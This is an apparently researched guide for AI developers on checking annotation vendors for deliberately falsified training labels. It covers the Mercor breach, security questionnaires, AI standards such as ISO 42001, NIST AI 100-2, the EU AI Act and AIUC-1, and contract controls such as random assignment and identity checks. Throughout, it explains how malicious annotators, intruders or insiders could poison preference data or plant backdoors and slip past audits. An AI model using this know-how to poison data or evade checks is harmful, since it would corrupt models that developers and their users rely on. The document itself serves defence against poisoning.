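Mercor's notice mentions downloaded data but not altered data. The notice was meant to tell people about their personal information, so it would not be expected to discuss labels. Neither Nolan's article nor the published accounts of the lawsuits mention a check for altered labels. Mercor may have checked and told its customers privately, since its spokesperson promised to communicate with them directly.

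The case shows that outsiders can get into a large annotation vendor's systems and stay there for up to a week. The public evidence doesn't establish whether they changed any labels or could have. Someone who can copy a database may not have permission to write to it, and an extortion group makes its money from stolen data without needing to alter it.

An intruder at Mercor could not have changed a copy that a customer received before 24 March and kept itself. The labels at risk are those that were stored at Mercor during the breach and delivered afterwards. For these, the customer should ask which credentials the intruder obtained, whether any of them allowed changes to labels or instructions, and whether Mercor has compared the labels with a backup from before 24 March. Labels made during the breach would not be in that backup, so checking them requires the edit history.

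If the stolen files include hidden test items, a malicious annotator who obtains them could also answer those items correctly and falsify other labels. Customers should therefore ask Mercor whether it has replaced its test items since March. The job advertisement describes a customer audit every quarter, which may be a good opportunity to ask. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies whose audit requests Mercor has to answer.

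## Sending and reading vendor questionnaires

A buyer can ask a vendor anything in a questionnaire, including how it would catch a malicious annotator. But the vendor writes its own answers, and the usual templates were designed for software and cloud suppliers. An assessor needs to know what a template leaves out, how far to trust a completed one, and which questions to add.

### The SIG

The SIG (Standardized Information Gathering) questionnaire belongs to Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 subject areas, including access control, staff security, privacy, subcontractors and artificial intelligence. A company pays $7,000 a year to license the questions. The 2026 edition refers to ISO 42001, an AI management standard that covers data collection and model training, according to Shared Assessments'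 *Coming Soon*.

The length of the SIG depends on the version. Prevalent's *Standard Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire Explained* lists Lite, Core and Detail versions. ComplyDog's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* collects published figures of 126, 128 and 150 questions for Lite, and of 825 and 855 for Core. The figures conflict because the SIG changes every year and buyers choose their own questions from a library of 1,855. A vendor's claim to have completed the SIG is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor specifies the edition and the subjects covered.

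Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) recommends sending SIG Lite to lower-risk suppliers and SIG Core to those that hold highly sensitive data or provide services critical to the business. A label buyer can justify sending Core on the grounds that labeling is a critical service, even if the vendor sees only harmless public prompts.

No one but the vendor has to check its questionnaire answers. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* warns that the SIG template doesn't include correct answers, so buyers have to decide which answers are acceptable.

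### The CAIQ and the AI-CAIQ

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, owns the CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire). The current version came out in January 2026 and consists of yes/no questions in 17 subject areas, according to the Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*, also from the Alliance, gives the total as 283 questions. A vendor can submit its answers to the Alliance's STAR Registry as a self-assessment. It can also have them scored by an AI service called Valid-AI-ted, and it gets a badge if it passes. A badge is weak evidence of the vendor's actual practices because the AI judges the vendor's written answers.

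The AI-CAIQ extends the CAIQ to AI systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) describes a section where respondents justify their answers and provide evidence. The questionnaire has 320 questions, which follow the 18 subject areas of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). One of these areas, model security, includes model poisoning. Vendors can submit a self-assessment (Level 1) or pay for a third-party audit (Level 2), and a buyer should ask which one it is looking at.

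The AI-CAIQ looks like the most promising standard template for a label buyer, but its implementation guidance is for model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers, cloud providers and AI customers. A label vendor doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so it could mark many questions "not applicable" in good faith.

### HECVAT

American universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). University staff created it with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and two partner organisations. It covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance (EDUCAUSE, *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*). A label buyer may come across a completed HECVAT if the vendor also sells to universities.

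The length of the current version, HECVAT 4, varies because the vendor's first answers determine which later questions apply. The most significant addition, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, is the questionnaire's first section on AI. A vendor that describes its service as human labelling, with no AI, might never reach that section.

The university then scores the answers and can mark some questions as non-negotiable, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4*. The University of Massachusetts, which uses the HECVAT to speed up purchasing, tells suppliers that it provides a "standardized, objective dataset". The answers are standardised, but "objective" is an overstatement because the supplier wrote them. Some suppliers fill in the form once for all customers. LiquidFiles' *HECVAT*, for example, offers a completed workbook to download. This saves time, but answers prepared for all customers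 can't describe the people and instructions on one buyer's project.

### Counting what a template covers

Buyers can count how many questions in a template concern labels. The first 66 of the 261 questions in CAIQ version 4.0.2, an older edition, cover audits, application security, business continuity, change control and most of the encryption section. For this count, a question concerns confidentiality or access if it is in the encryption section or contains the word "confidentiality" or "unauthorized", and it concerns data accuracy if it mentions accurate, complete or correct data, or data integrity.

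| Subject | Questions, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality or access | 20 |
| Data accuracy, in the broadest sense | 1 |
| Poisoning, labelling or annotators | 0 |

The only question about accuracy is also among the 20: "Is the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of backup data ensured?" A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if its backups preserved all 500 falsified labels in the invented batch.

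The question that comes closest to covering bulk tampering is "Is the unauthorized addition, removal, update, and management of organization assets restricted?" Finished labels are arguably assets, but a vendor will probably take the word to mean servers and software.

These figures cover only part of the CAIQ. The other 195 questions include the sections on data, access, staff and suppliers, where questions about accuracy are more likely, and the AI-CAIQ adds more. An assessor can repeat the count on the edition a vendor has completed by searching for "accura", "integrity", "poison", "label" and "annotat". Someone still has to read the results, because "label" may refer to marking documents as confidential.

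### How far to trust the answers

In the CAIQ, a "yes" means that the vendor has implemented the control. The vendor doesn't have to explain how, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2* (2022). Two completed copies show what buyers can receive as a result.

The company Present answered yes to 34 of the first 43 questions. In 14 of those answers, the explanation refers to ISO 27001, often in the same words, so a buyer who already has the certificate learns very little from them. Present also said it backs up data, but answered "NA" to the question about the integrity of its backups and didn't explain why. There may be a good reason, such as another company being responsible for the backups. Present's eight plain "no" answers are more useful because they give the buyer something to follow up.

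Another company answered yes to 60 of the first 66 questions in its *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2* and explained only one of those 60 answers. That question was whether customers can manage their own encryption keys. The company wrote that customers receive unique identifiers and have no direct access to its infrastructure, which doesn't address the question.

Two questionnaires are too few to estimate how often vendors answer wrongly. That would require inspecting the vendors behind a large sample of completed questionnaires. Neither Shared Assessments nor the Cloud Security Alliance cites such a study in announcing the latest edition of its questionnaire. A buyer should therefore treat a yes without supporting evidence as a claim of unknown reliability rather than as false.

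Software now also writes some of the answers. ProcessUnity, which sells tools for managing supplier risk, has a feature that reads a vendor's documents and suggests yes or no. According to its help page, if the relevant section is missing, the AI may use a loosely related passage and suggest an inaccurate answer. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a notice for an August webinar, says that reviewing responses can take significant time and expertise, and that buyers' staff have begun exploring whether AI can help. One program could therefore evaluate answers that another wrote. The assessor should ask which person at the vendor approved the answers, and send that person any follow-up questions.

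Questionnaires can still be useful. If the answers are part of the contract, a false answer may give the buyer a legal claim, and a vendor that knows this has a reason to answer carefully. A questionnaire can also reveal that a vendor has never thought about the problem.

Both arguments are sound, but they are much stronger when the questions are specific. Any vendor can write "Yes, we have quality controls", and that would be hard to prove false in a dispute, whereas "We removed 14 annotators last quarter" can be checked against records. A legal claim also comes late, because the developer may discover the false labels only after training on them.

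### Asking for evidence that could prove the answer false

Some organisations already try to get better answers. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives two sample answers to each question, one too vague and one specific enough to evaluate. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) tells vendors to state what evidence supports each response. GovRAMP, which works on the security of government vendors, wants claims about data use to be verifiable and suggests requesting documents the vendor already has instead of sending another form.

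A label buyer can combine these ideas. Take the question "Do you have quality controls?" A vendor could honestly say yes if one manager looked at ten labels a month. The buyer could replace it with this request, which targets **careless or fraudulent work**:

*List everyone who worked as an annotator last quarter, using codes instead of names. For each person, give the number of hidden test items they answered and the number they failed, by subject. Mark everyone you removed, with the date, and say what you did with their earlier labels.*

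A table of test results that includes failures is a stronger answer than "We use gold-standard tasks and several stages of review." Suppose the 400 annotators in the example batch each answer 20 hidden test items, and an honest annotator has a 5% chance of failing each one. The chance of passing all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so roughly 143 people should have perfect scores and the other 257 at least one failure. If the table shows 390 perfect scores, the items may be too easy, annotators may be sharing the answers, or somebody may have invented the numbers.

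The buyer can also check the table against the delivered file. If both use the same annotator codes, an annotator the vendor removed on 3 May should have no labels from 10 May.

The other four sources of bad labels, and subcontractors, need their own questions. The figures in the sample answers below are invented.

To gauge honest error, the buyer should ask how many items two annotators judged independently last quarter, and how often they disagreed on each subject. Asking "Are your labels accurate?" is less useful, because the vendor can reply "over 98%" without saying who decided what was correct. In a strong answer, the vendor might report 4,000 comparisons, with disagreement on 15% overall and 28% on medical advice, and attach the change it then made to the instructions. The buyer can test these rates by having its own staff judge some of the same items. If disagreement on difficult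 preference questions is very low, the buyer should follow up, since the annotators may be able to see each other's choices.

**Malicious annotator.** Vendors usually answer "Do you screen your annotators?" by citing background checks and confidentiality agreements. This is weak evidence, because all ten malicious annotators could have passed the checks and signed the agreements. A better question is: "How would you find someone who does well on hidden test items but reverses labels on one subject? Send the latest results of that check, everyone it flagged and what you decided." In a strong answer, the vendor compares each annotator with colleagues on every subject, lists six people whose labels looked unusual and explains why it cleared or removed each one. The vendor may add that it has never confirmed a case of sabotage, which is believable if the results show that it looked for one.

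**Intruder.** The buyer should ask whether the vendor requires a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, but a yes doesn't show what happened when somebody got past it. The buyer should also request a list of last quarter's sessions in which an account created or changed labels from a device or country it had not used before, with the outcome of each investigation. "Two-step login is mandatory and we are SOC 2 compliant" is a weak answer. A strong answer might list 40 sessions, with 38 traced to new laptops or travel and two to stolen passwords, after which the vendor had 180 labels redone. The assessor can then pick three sessions and ask to see the login records.

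**Bulk changes by insiders.** The buyer should ask how many people can change finished labels or instructions, and request the edit history of one recent project, showing who approved each change that affected more than 100 labels. Asking whether access is based on job role is less useful, because nearly every vendor can answer yes to that too. A strong answer might list 14 accounts and include the exported history and every dated version of the instructions. It is still strong if one approval came a day late, but an answer that only describes the access policy is weak. Someone with enough access might be able to edit the export before sending it, so the assessor should watch the vendor produce it on a video call. The number of accounts should match the member list in the labelling tool.

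**Subcontractors.** A vendor can answer "Do you assess your suppliers?" by saying that every partner signs its security terms, but this is a weak answer because it isn't about the labels. The buyer should ask for the name of each company whose workers can create or change the buyer's labels, the company's share of those labels, its workers' failure rate on hidden test items, and the date the vendor last checked its work. In a strong answer, the companies' shares and the vendor's own share add up to 100%. The answer might also show that one company's workers failed twice as often as the others, and what the vendor did about it. The buyer can recalculate the shares if the delivered file identifies the company behind each label.

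### When a vendor can't or won't provide the evidence

Vendors can have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Results from other customers' projects may be confidential, and a list of failures by name could breach annotators' privacy. The vendor can address most of these concerns by replacing names with codes and reporting percentages, and can show the remaining evidence on a screen without sending a file. If a new vendor has no results from last quarter, the buyer can ask for the same evidence from a small paid trial.

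If the vendor doesn't collect the data, a plain "no" is useful because the buyer then knows which checks to run itself or require in the contract. If a vendor claims to run a check but won't show any results from it, even with names and customers removed, the buyer should give it no credit for that check.

A dishonest vendor could still invent all six answers, though it would have to make them agree with one another, with the codes and dates in the delivered file, and with whatever the assessor asks to see on the call. That is much harder than writing "yes" six times, but an assessor who suspects the vendor itself will need to examine the labels.

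## Using AI standards that name data poisoning or labelling

Buyers can take some of their questions about falsified labels from recent AI standards, several of which mention data poisoning, labelling or both. Some of these standards come with an independent audit. They differ in how much they cover human annotators, and in whether they require someone to test the labels or only require the company to have a policy for handling them.

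### ISO standards for AI data

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001. It sets requirements for an AI management system and has its own annex of controls. Legara (2026) explains in *What boards should demand from AI* that an AI audit can examine a company's management practices or the performance of a particular model. An ISO 42001 certificate comes from an audit of management practices.

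Five of the controls concern data. Four require the company to document how it manages data for developing AI, how it acquires and selects the data, where the data came from and how it prepares them. The fifth requires it to set quality requirements and ensure that the data meet them. The accompanying guidance mentions labelling as a way of preparing data and gives data poisoning as an example of a security threat specific to AI. None of the five specifically covers annotators, though another control requires the company to document which people its AI systems depend on and what skills they have.

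The quality control is the closest ISO 42001 comes to testing the labels, but the company sets the requirement itself. One vendor might require that reviewers accept 95% of all labels. Another might require second opinions on part of every annotator's work in every subject, and an investigation of any annotator who disagrees with colleagues unusually often. Both could conform to the standard, but only the second would have a good chance of finding a malicious annotator.

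The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, goes into more detail. Part 2 defines quality measures such as accuracy, completeness and consistency. Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality, so an auditor could assess a vendor against them. Part 4 gives guidance on the process, including how to organise the labelling of training data.

The stated scope of Part 4 covers labelling but doesn't mention deliberate falsification. The series can still help a vendor notice that something is wrong, because a measured error rate counts falsified labels along with mistakes. But a vendor that treats a high error rate as a quality problem will probably clarify the instructions or retrain the annotator, and neither would stop someone who reverses labels on purpose.

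### Guidance on poisoning

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), classifies data poisoning by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the model perform worse overall, a targeted attack changes its response to a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack changes its response to inputs that contain a trigger.

NIST also considers whether the attacker can choose the labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters the examples but has no control over their labels. By contrast, an annotator who ranks other people's answers controls only the labels.

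These terms are useful for checking a vendor's risk register. If the entry on poisoning mentions only "reduced model accuracy", it describes an availability attack, and the vendor may never have considered reversals confined to one subject. NIST also describes defences, such as removing suspicious examples before training. But its taxonomy sets no requirements for vendors, so an auditor can't certify a vendor against it.

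*AI Data Security* is more practical. Three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) published it in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stop resembling its training data. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, verifying files with checksums, signing revisions digitally, encrypting data and restricting access.

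These measures help keep labels unaltered, but the 500 falsified labels in the invented batch would pass all these checks. The agencies' advice to look for anomalies in the data before training could help more. However, the guidance has no section on annotators, so the developer has to work out what an anomaly looks like in human judgements. Like NIST's taxonomy, the guidance is voluntary and comes without a certificate.

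ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 as TS 104 223 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI expects developers and operators to consider data poisoning when they analyse threats. It also requires developers to record how they obtained public training data, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. This rule covers data from the web, but the same reasoning applies to purchased labels.

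ETSI's requirements also apply to "data custodians", who control data permissions and the data's integrity. An annotation vendor is arguably one, though ETSI doesn't discuss annotators separately. The testing ETSI requires is a security assessment of the model or system before release, which a developer could complete without checking any labels. ETSI doesn't issue certificates, but a buyer could ask an independent auditor to assess a vendor against the requirements.

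### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, the basis of the AI-CAIQ questionnaire, includes a control on preventing and detecting data poisoning. It therefore addresses poisoning more directly than SOC 2 or ISO 27001 does, but its controls still let the company choose the methods.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* tell AI developers to include the selection of training data in their audit and assurance policies, and to have quality assurance policies on testing, validation and performance monitoring. A developer could follow this advice with a written policy of auditing its choice of training data once a year. Such an audit might confirm that a manager approved the vendor and the price, without anyone checking whether the annotator chose the better of two answers.

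An outside auditor can examine a company against the matrix. An annotation vendor would first have to decide which of the matrix's roles fits it, which is also a problem when it fills in the questionnaire. The buyer should ask which role the vendor chose and which controls it then marked as not applicable.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law, so compliance isn't voluntary. Article 10 covers the data used to train high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It names annotation and labelling among the operations that a company's data governance must cover. It also requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls "data poisoning".

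Together, the two articles give a developer a strong reason to look for falsified labels, but they don't prescribe how to test for them. The phrase "to the best extent possible" also leaves room for argument about how many errors are acceptable. For example, a developer that took one judgement per comparison might disagree with a regulator about whether a second would have been too expensive.

The articles don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The European Commission had wanted the delay to depend on whether supporting standards were ready. Lawmakers dropped that idea and fixed the dates, according to *AI governance*, a guide from the software company WunderGraph. Developers may therefore have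 to comply before any official standard explains what Article 10 means for annotation.

Many purchased labels will also fall outside these articles, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. The Act has had separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. But a developer that sells a model for use in a high-risk system, such as hiring software, should expect customers to ask about its training data, because the company that supplies the finished system must meet Article 10.

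That company can't pass the responsibility to an annotation vendor, but the Act's introductory text says the company may use outside firms that offer certified checks of data governance and dataset integrity. Certifiers are only beginning to respond. In October 2026, the certification body BSI launched a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI will review datasets where applicable. The pilot helps companies prepare but doesn't yet lead to formal certification under the Act. BSI's research found that only 28% of business leaders knew what data sources their companies used to train or deploy AI models, so some companies would struggle to name the vendors to check.

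An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't settle the matter either. WunderGraph points out that it doesn't by itself establish compliance with the Act.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Schellman (2026), the first accounting firm authorised to audit against it, lists its six subjects as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

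AIUC-1 requires more direct product testing than the other standards do. According to Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm that performs these audits, an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC sends the agent thousands of hostile prompts before issuing a certificate. AIUC then retests the agent's behaviour every quarter. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 tests for invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text an agent reads. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major weaknesses.

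An unofficial guide from Open Cybersecurity includes data poisoning among the attacks in the quarterly tests. These tests target a finished agent, which is different from checking the labels used to train it. Open Cybersecurity's summary of the data and privacy requirements is mostly about secrecy, covering leaks, exposure of intellectual property and training on sensitive information without permission.

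AIUC also accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents, roles that are usually separate. The insurance gives it a good reason to test carefully, because it may have to pay when an insured agent fails. But it also benefits when more companies pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that a new certification has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and that AIUC-1 has only begun that process.

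The table compares the eight documents on the points that matter most to a label buyer.

| Document | Does it mention poisoning? | Does it mention human annotators? | Does it require a test of the labels? | Can an outsider certify or examine the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, in its guidance | Labelling, but no control specific to annotators | Only against the company's own quality requirements | Yes |
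| ISO/IEC 5259 | Not in the scope of Part 4 | Yes, through its guidance on organising labelling | It offers quality measures, but no test for sabotage | An auditor could use Part 3 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Yes | Not as a separate role | No fixed test | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, according to an unofficial guide | No, its subject is AI agents | No, AIUC tests the agent | Only for the vendor's own AI agents |
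| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, in detail | It covers attackers who control labels | No | No |
| *AI Data Security* | Yes | No section on them | No, but it recommends looking for anomalies | No |
| ETSI baseline | Yes | Not as a separate group | No, it requires tests of the model or system | An auditor could use it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes | Article 10 names annotation and labelling | No specific test | The law applies to the high-risk system, not the vendor |

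None of the eight combines a certificate for the vendor with a compulsory test for deliberately falsified labels.

### SOC 2 reports combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC began offering SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together as one assurance for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Broadly, SOC 2 covers the company's controls, and AIUC-1 adds an examination of how an agent behaves. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

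What a reader could learn about purchased labels depends on which company the report covers. If it covers an AI developer, the SOC 2 part might describe how the developer reviews its annotation vendors. The AIUC-1 part might show some effects of false labels, but only if those effects appear often enough in the tests and a tester recognises them.

Suppose falsified labels make an agent recommend one company's product in 2% of its answers on a subject. If testers ask 50 questions on that subject, they have about a 64% chance of seeing the recommendation at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A single recommendation might look ordinary, and the testers would have little reason to suspect the labels. If the attacker planted a backdoor instead, the agent could answer all 50 questions normally unless one contained the trigger.

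For an annotation vendor, the examination would cover the vendor's own AI agent, such as a program that interviews applicants or suggests labels to annotators. An agent that suggests labels would be worth testing because annotators may accept a bad suggestion without thinking about it. But the AIUC-1 part wouldn't assess the work of the ten people in the invented batch, because they are not AI agents. The SOC 2 part would cover their work only if the vendor had included the annotation service in the examination and listed a control for checking labels.

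Testing behaviour is still progress. In a 2025 AICPA webcast, Cathy Cobey of the accounting firm EY said that AI assurance would probably need new industry-specific frameworks tailored to outcomes, not just governance controls (Arman, 2025, *A&A Focus recap*). For an agent, the outcome is what it does in response to a prompt. A comparable examination of an annotation vendor, whose outcome is its labels, would have to include someone judging a sample of those labels again.

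### Are auditors improvising?

In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that auditors were improvising on AI and that the AICPA had not acted. The first claim was fair. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, advises companies to fit AI risks into the existing SOC 2 criteria, using the general internal control framework on which they are based. This is a sensible way to use criteria written for every kind of service company, but it leaves individual auditors to decide a lot, such as whether login alerts alone satisfy the monitoring criterion.

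Auditors also have to decide when AI is relevant to an examination. KPMG offers training on that question, and notes that companies now use AI to deliver services, operate controls, develop software and monitor their systems.

The Alliance's criticism of the AICPA is now out of date. In October, the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group asked for comments on a draft of new criteria that includes a point of focus on data poisoning (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The AICPA had already announced the combined assurance with AIUC earlier that month. But the draft is not yet in force, so an assessor reading a current SOC 2 report should still expect auditors to differ in how they treat AI.

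### What an ISO 42001 certificate says about a vendor

ISO 42001 is the most likely of these standards to appear in an annotation vendor's sales material, because companies can be certified against it. A buyer can check the certificate the same way as an ISO 27001 certificate. Legara notes that since July 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence required of bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001. The buyer should ask whether the certification body is accredited for ISO 42001 specifically.

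The scope of an ISO 42001 certificate needs careful reading because the standard requires a company to determine its role in relation to AI systems. An annotation vendor may be both a data supplier, when it sells labels, and an AI developer, when it builds software that suggests them. A scope such as "development of an AI-assisted labelling platform" could leave out the annotators. "Provision of human-labelled training data" would be much better for a label buyer. The entries on Appen's ISO 27001 certificate differ in a similar way.

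The buyer should also check that the certificate covers the company that will do the work. If the vendor hires through staffing agencies, the agencies' annotators may work outside the vendor's management system. ISO 42001 has a control on suppliers, but, as with ISO 27001, a vendor might meet it by reviewing an agency's documents.

Even with a suitable scope, the certificate alone would be very unlikely to expose the ten malicious annotators. The auditor would look for a documented labelling process, a quality requirement and records showing that the vendor met it, and all of these could be in order. The ten falsified only 0.5% of the batch, which would barely affect whether it met a requirement for overall accuracy, and the auditor would not have to judge the comparisons again.

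ISO 42001 does improve on ISO 27001 in one respect, by requiring a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. This gives a vendor less excuse for rating the risk of a poisoned batch only by the contract it might lose. The assessment works best if the vendor knows what the labels are for, which developers often keep secret. A vendor that doesn't know its labels will train a medical chatbot can't give much thought to the patients. The developer can tell the vendor which subjects are sensitive without revealing the product.

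A certified vendor should be able to show the buyer its written quality requirement for labels and the latest results. If the requirement applies to each annotator and each subject, and the results include people the vendor investigated, the certified system might well have caught the ten. If the requirement is a single accuracy figure for the whole batch, the buyer should assume that the system would have missed them.

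## Writing integrity requirements and having them audited

None of the usual certificates requires an annotation vendor to check for deliberately falsified labels, so a buyer who wants this check has to put it in the contract. The table lists eight controls to ask for.

| Control | Route it blocks | Evidence to demand | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the account holder is the person working | Rented, sold or stolen accounts | Dates and results of identity checks, including failures | Annotators' privacy | The owner passes the check, then hands the account back |
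| Random assignment | Choosing tasks on one subject | Assignment log, with skipped tasks | Less freedom to match people to tasks | Annotators skip tasks until they get the ones they want |
| Cap on each person's and site's share | One person or manager with bulk influence | Share of labels by person, site and subject | More annotators to train | One person runs several accounts |
| Independent reviewers | Annotators and reviewers who cooperate | Codes and employers of both people for each reviewed label | A second team | Reviewers approve without reading |
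| Signed, append-only records | Changes to finished labels | A day's records and the key to verify them | Changes to the labelling software | The record is accurate but the label is false |
| Approval of instruction changes | A manager who rewrites the instructions | Every version, with the buyer's approval | Slower corrections | Managers give new instructions by word of mouth |
| Disclosure of every subcontractor | Agencies the buyer doesn't know about | Names, and each company's share of the labels | The vendor reveals its suppliers | A subcontractor secretly passes the work on |
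| Notice of suspected tampering | None, but it limits the damage | List of suspended accounts, to compare with the notices | False alarms | The vendor calls it a quality problem |

### Who is really working

Several of these controls depend on knowing who each annotator is. A cap on each person's share does little if one person runs 40 accounts, and a signed record names the wrong annotator if the account holder has rented the account to someone else.

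People do trade in these accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offer accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators, and on similar platforms such as CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier pays more in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries, so annotators elsewhere have a reason to work under a European or American name. One contact with a Kenyan phone number asked a reporter with Spanish identity papers to open an Outlier account for him. He used a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. He claimed to prepare ten such accounts for work every day.

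The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so the experiment doesn't show whether the account would have passed. When the reporters tried to buy a finished account, the seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never delivered. Some of this market is therefore a scam on would-be annotators. The people who offered to work on rented accounts were more convincing. One had images of an Italian account that showed project names, dates and the proxy's address. Another said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half the pay, and a third said Outlier had blocked 40 accounts that his team used.

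These cases don't show how common the practice is. Help Net Security's *Who's on the other end?* (2026) reports a survey of American gig workers in which about a quarter said they had rented out an account. But the survey covered gig work in general, and TransUnion, which ran it, sells identity checks.

Most people who rent an account presumably just want the pay. But renting also gives a malicious annotator an easy way in and makes them hard to trace. Forty rented accounts producing 250 labels each would supply 10% of the hypothetical batch.

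An identity check at sign-up can't stop an owner who lets someone else use the account for a share of the pay. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* also provides for checks "at regular intervals", using selfies, video and government ID. A buyer should ask for checks at unpredictable times, on the device doing the work and with a deadline of a few minutes. An owner in Spain would then have to be available whenever someone in Kenya was working. If the vendor checks one in ten sessions at random, a rented account has about an 88% chance of being checked at least once in 20 sessions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Some owners would still pass, for example by connecting to the device remotely. Paying the same rate in every country would remove much of the reason to rent an account, though it would make labels more expensive.

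### Monitoring and its risks

A vendor could go further and watch annotators throughout their sessions. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers record Outlier workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective, found that someone could use the resulting file to reconstruct a video of the whole session.

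Scale AI called the claims unfounded. According to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that workers know about its practices and consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. It also says that screen recording is a separate tool, which workers on certain projects switch on themselves. Outlier's screen-monitoring terms provide for about one screenshot a minute and warn that private messages may appear in the screenshots, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026).

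Continuous monitoring can help a vendor notice that a different person has taken over an account, or that someone is pasting in a chatbot's answers. It does little against a malicious annotator, because recordings of honest work and of someone reversing a label both show a person reading two answers and clicking on one.

Stored recordings can also leak. The Mercor breach exposed workers' biometric data and screenshots, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*. Screenshots of labelling work can contain the customer's prompts and hidden test items as well.

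For most projects, continuous recording adds too little to justify the loss of privacy and the risk of storing the recordings. Random identity checks are a better choice if the vendor keeps only the date and result and deletes the images within days. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier's policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the service. Together with records of login times, devices and time spent on each task, random checks should be enough for most investigations. If an account is under suspicion, a short period of recording may be reasonable where the law allows it.

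### Limiting what one person can do

Random assignment is probably the best value of the eight controls, because it limits an attack on one subject even if nobody detects it. In the earlier case, ten malicious annotators put all 500 reversals into a subject with 2,000 comparisons, which falsified a quarter of them. If software had assigned the tasks at random, each annotator would have received about five comparisons on that subject, or about 50 in total, and reversing all of them would have falsified only 2.5% of the subject's comparisons.

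Annotators can defeat random assignment by skipping tasks until the subject they are targeting comes up. Some skips are legitimate (Nvidia's instructions, for example, told annotators which tasks to skip), so the vendor should record skips and investigate anyone who makes unusually many. Random assignment also works less well for specialist subjects. If only 20 doctors can judge the medical comparisons and three of them are malicious, those three will still get about 15% of the comparisons.

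It also makes detection harder, because five comparisons are too few to show that one annotator's labels on a subject are unusual. The vendor has to combine each person's results from several batches.

The cap on each person's share should apply within each sensitive subject as well as to the whole batch. A cap on each site's share must be much higher than the 0.25% that each annotator supplies in the invented batch. A site with 10% of the labels could still do serious damage, but the buyer could compare its labels with the other 90%.

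The buyer should also ask about bonuses, because they can work against a cap. A DiPLab researcher told Reuters that Outlier had offered workers $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. At that pace, an annotator would reach 250 labels in 30 hours.

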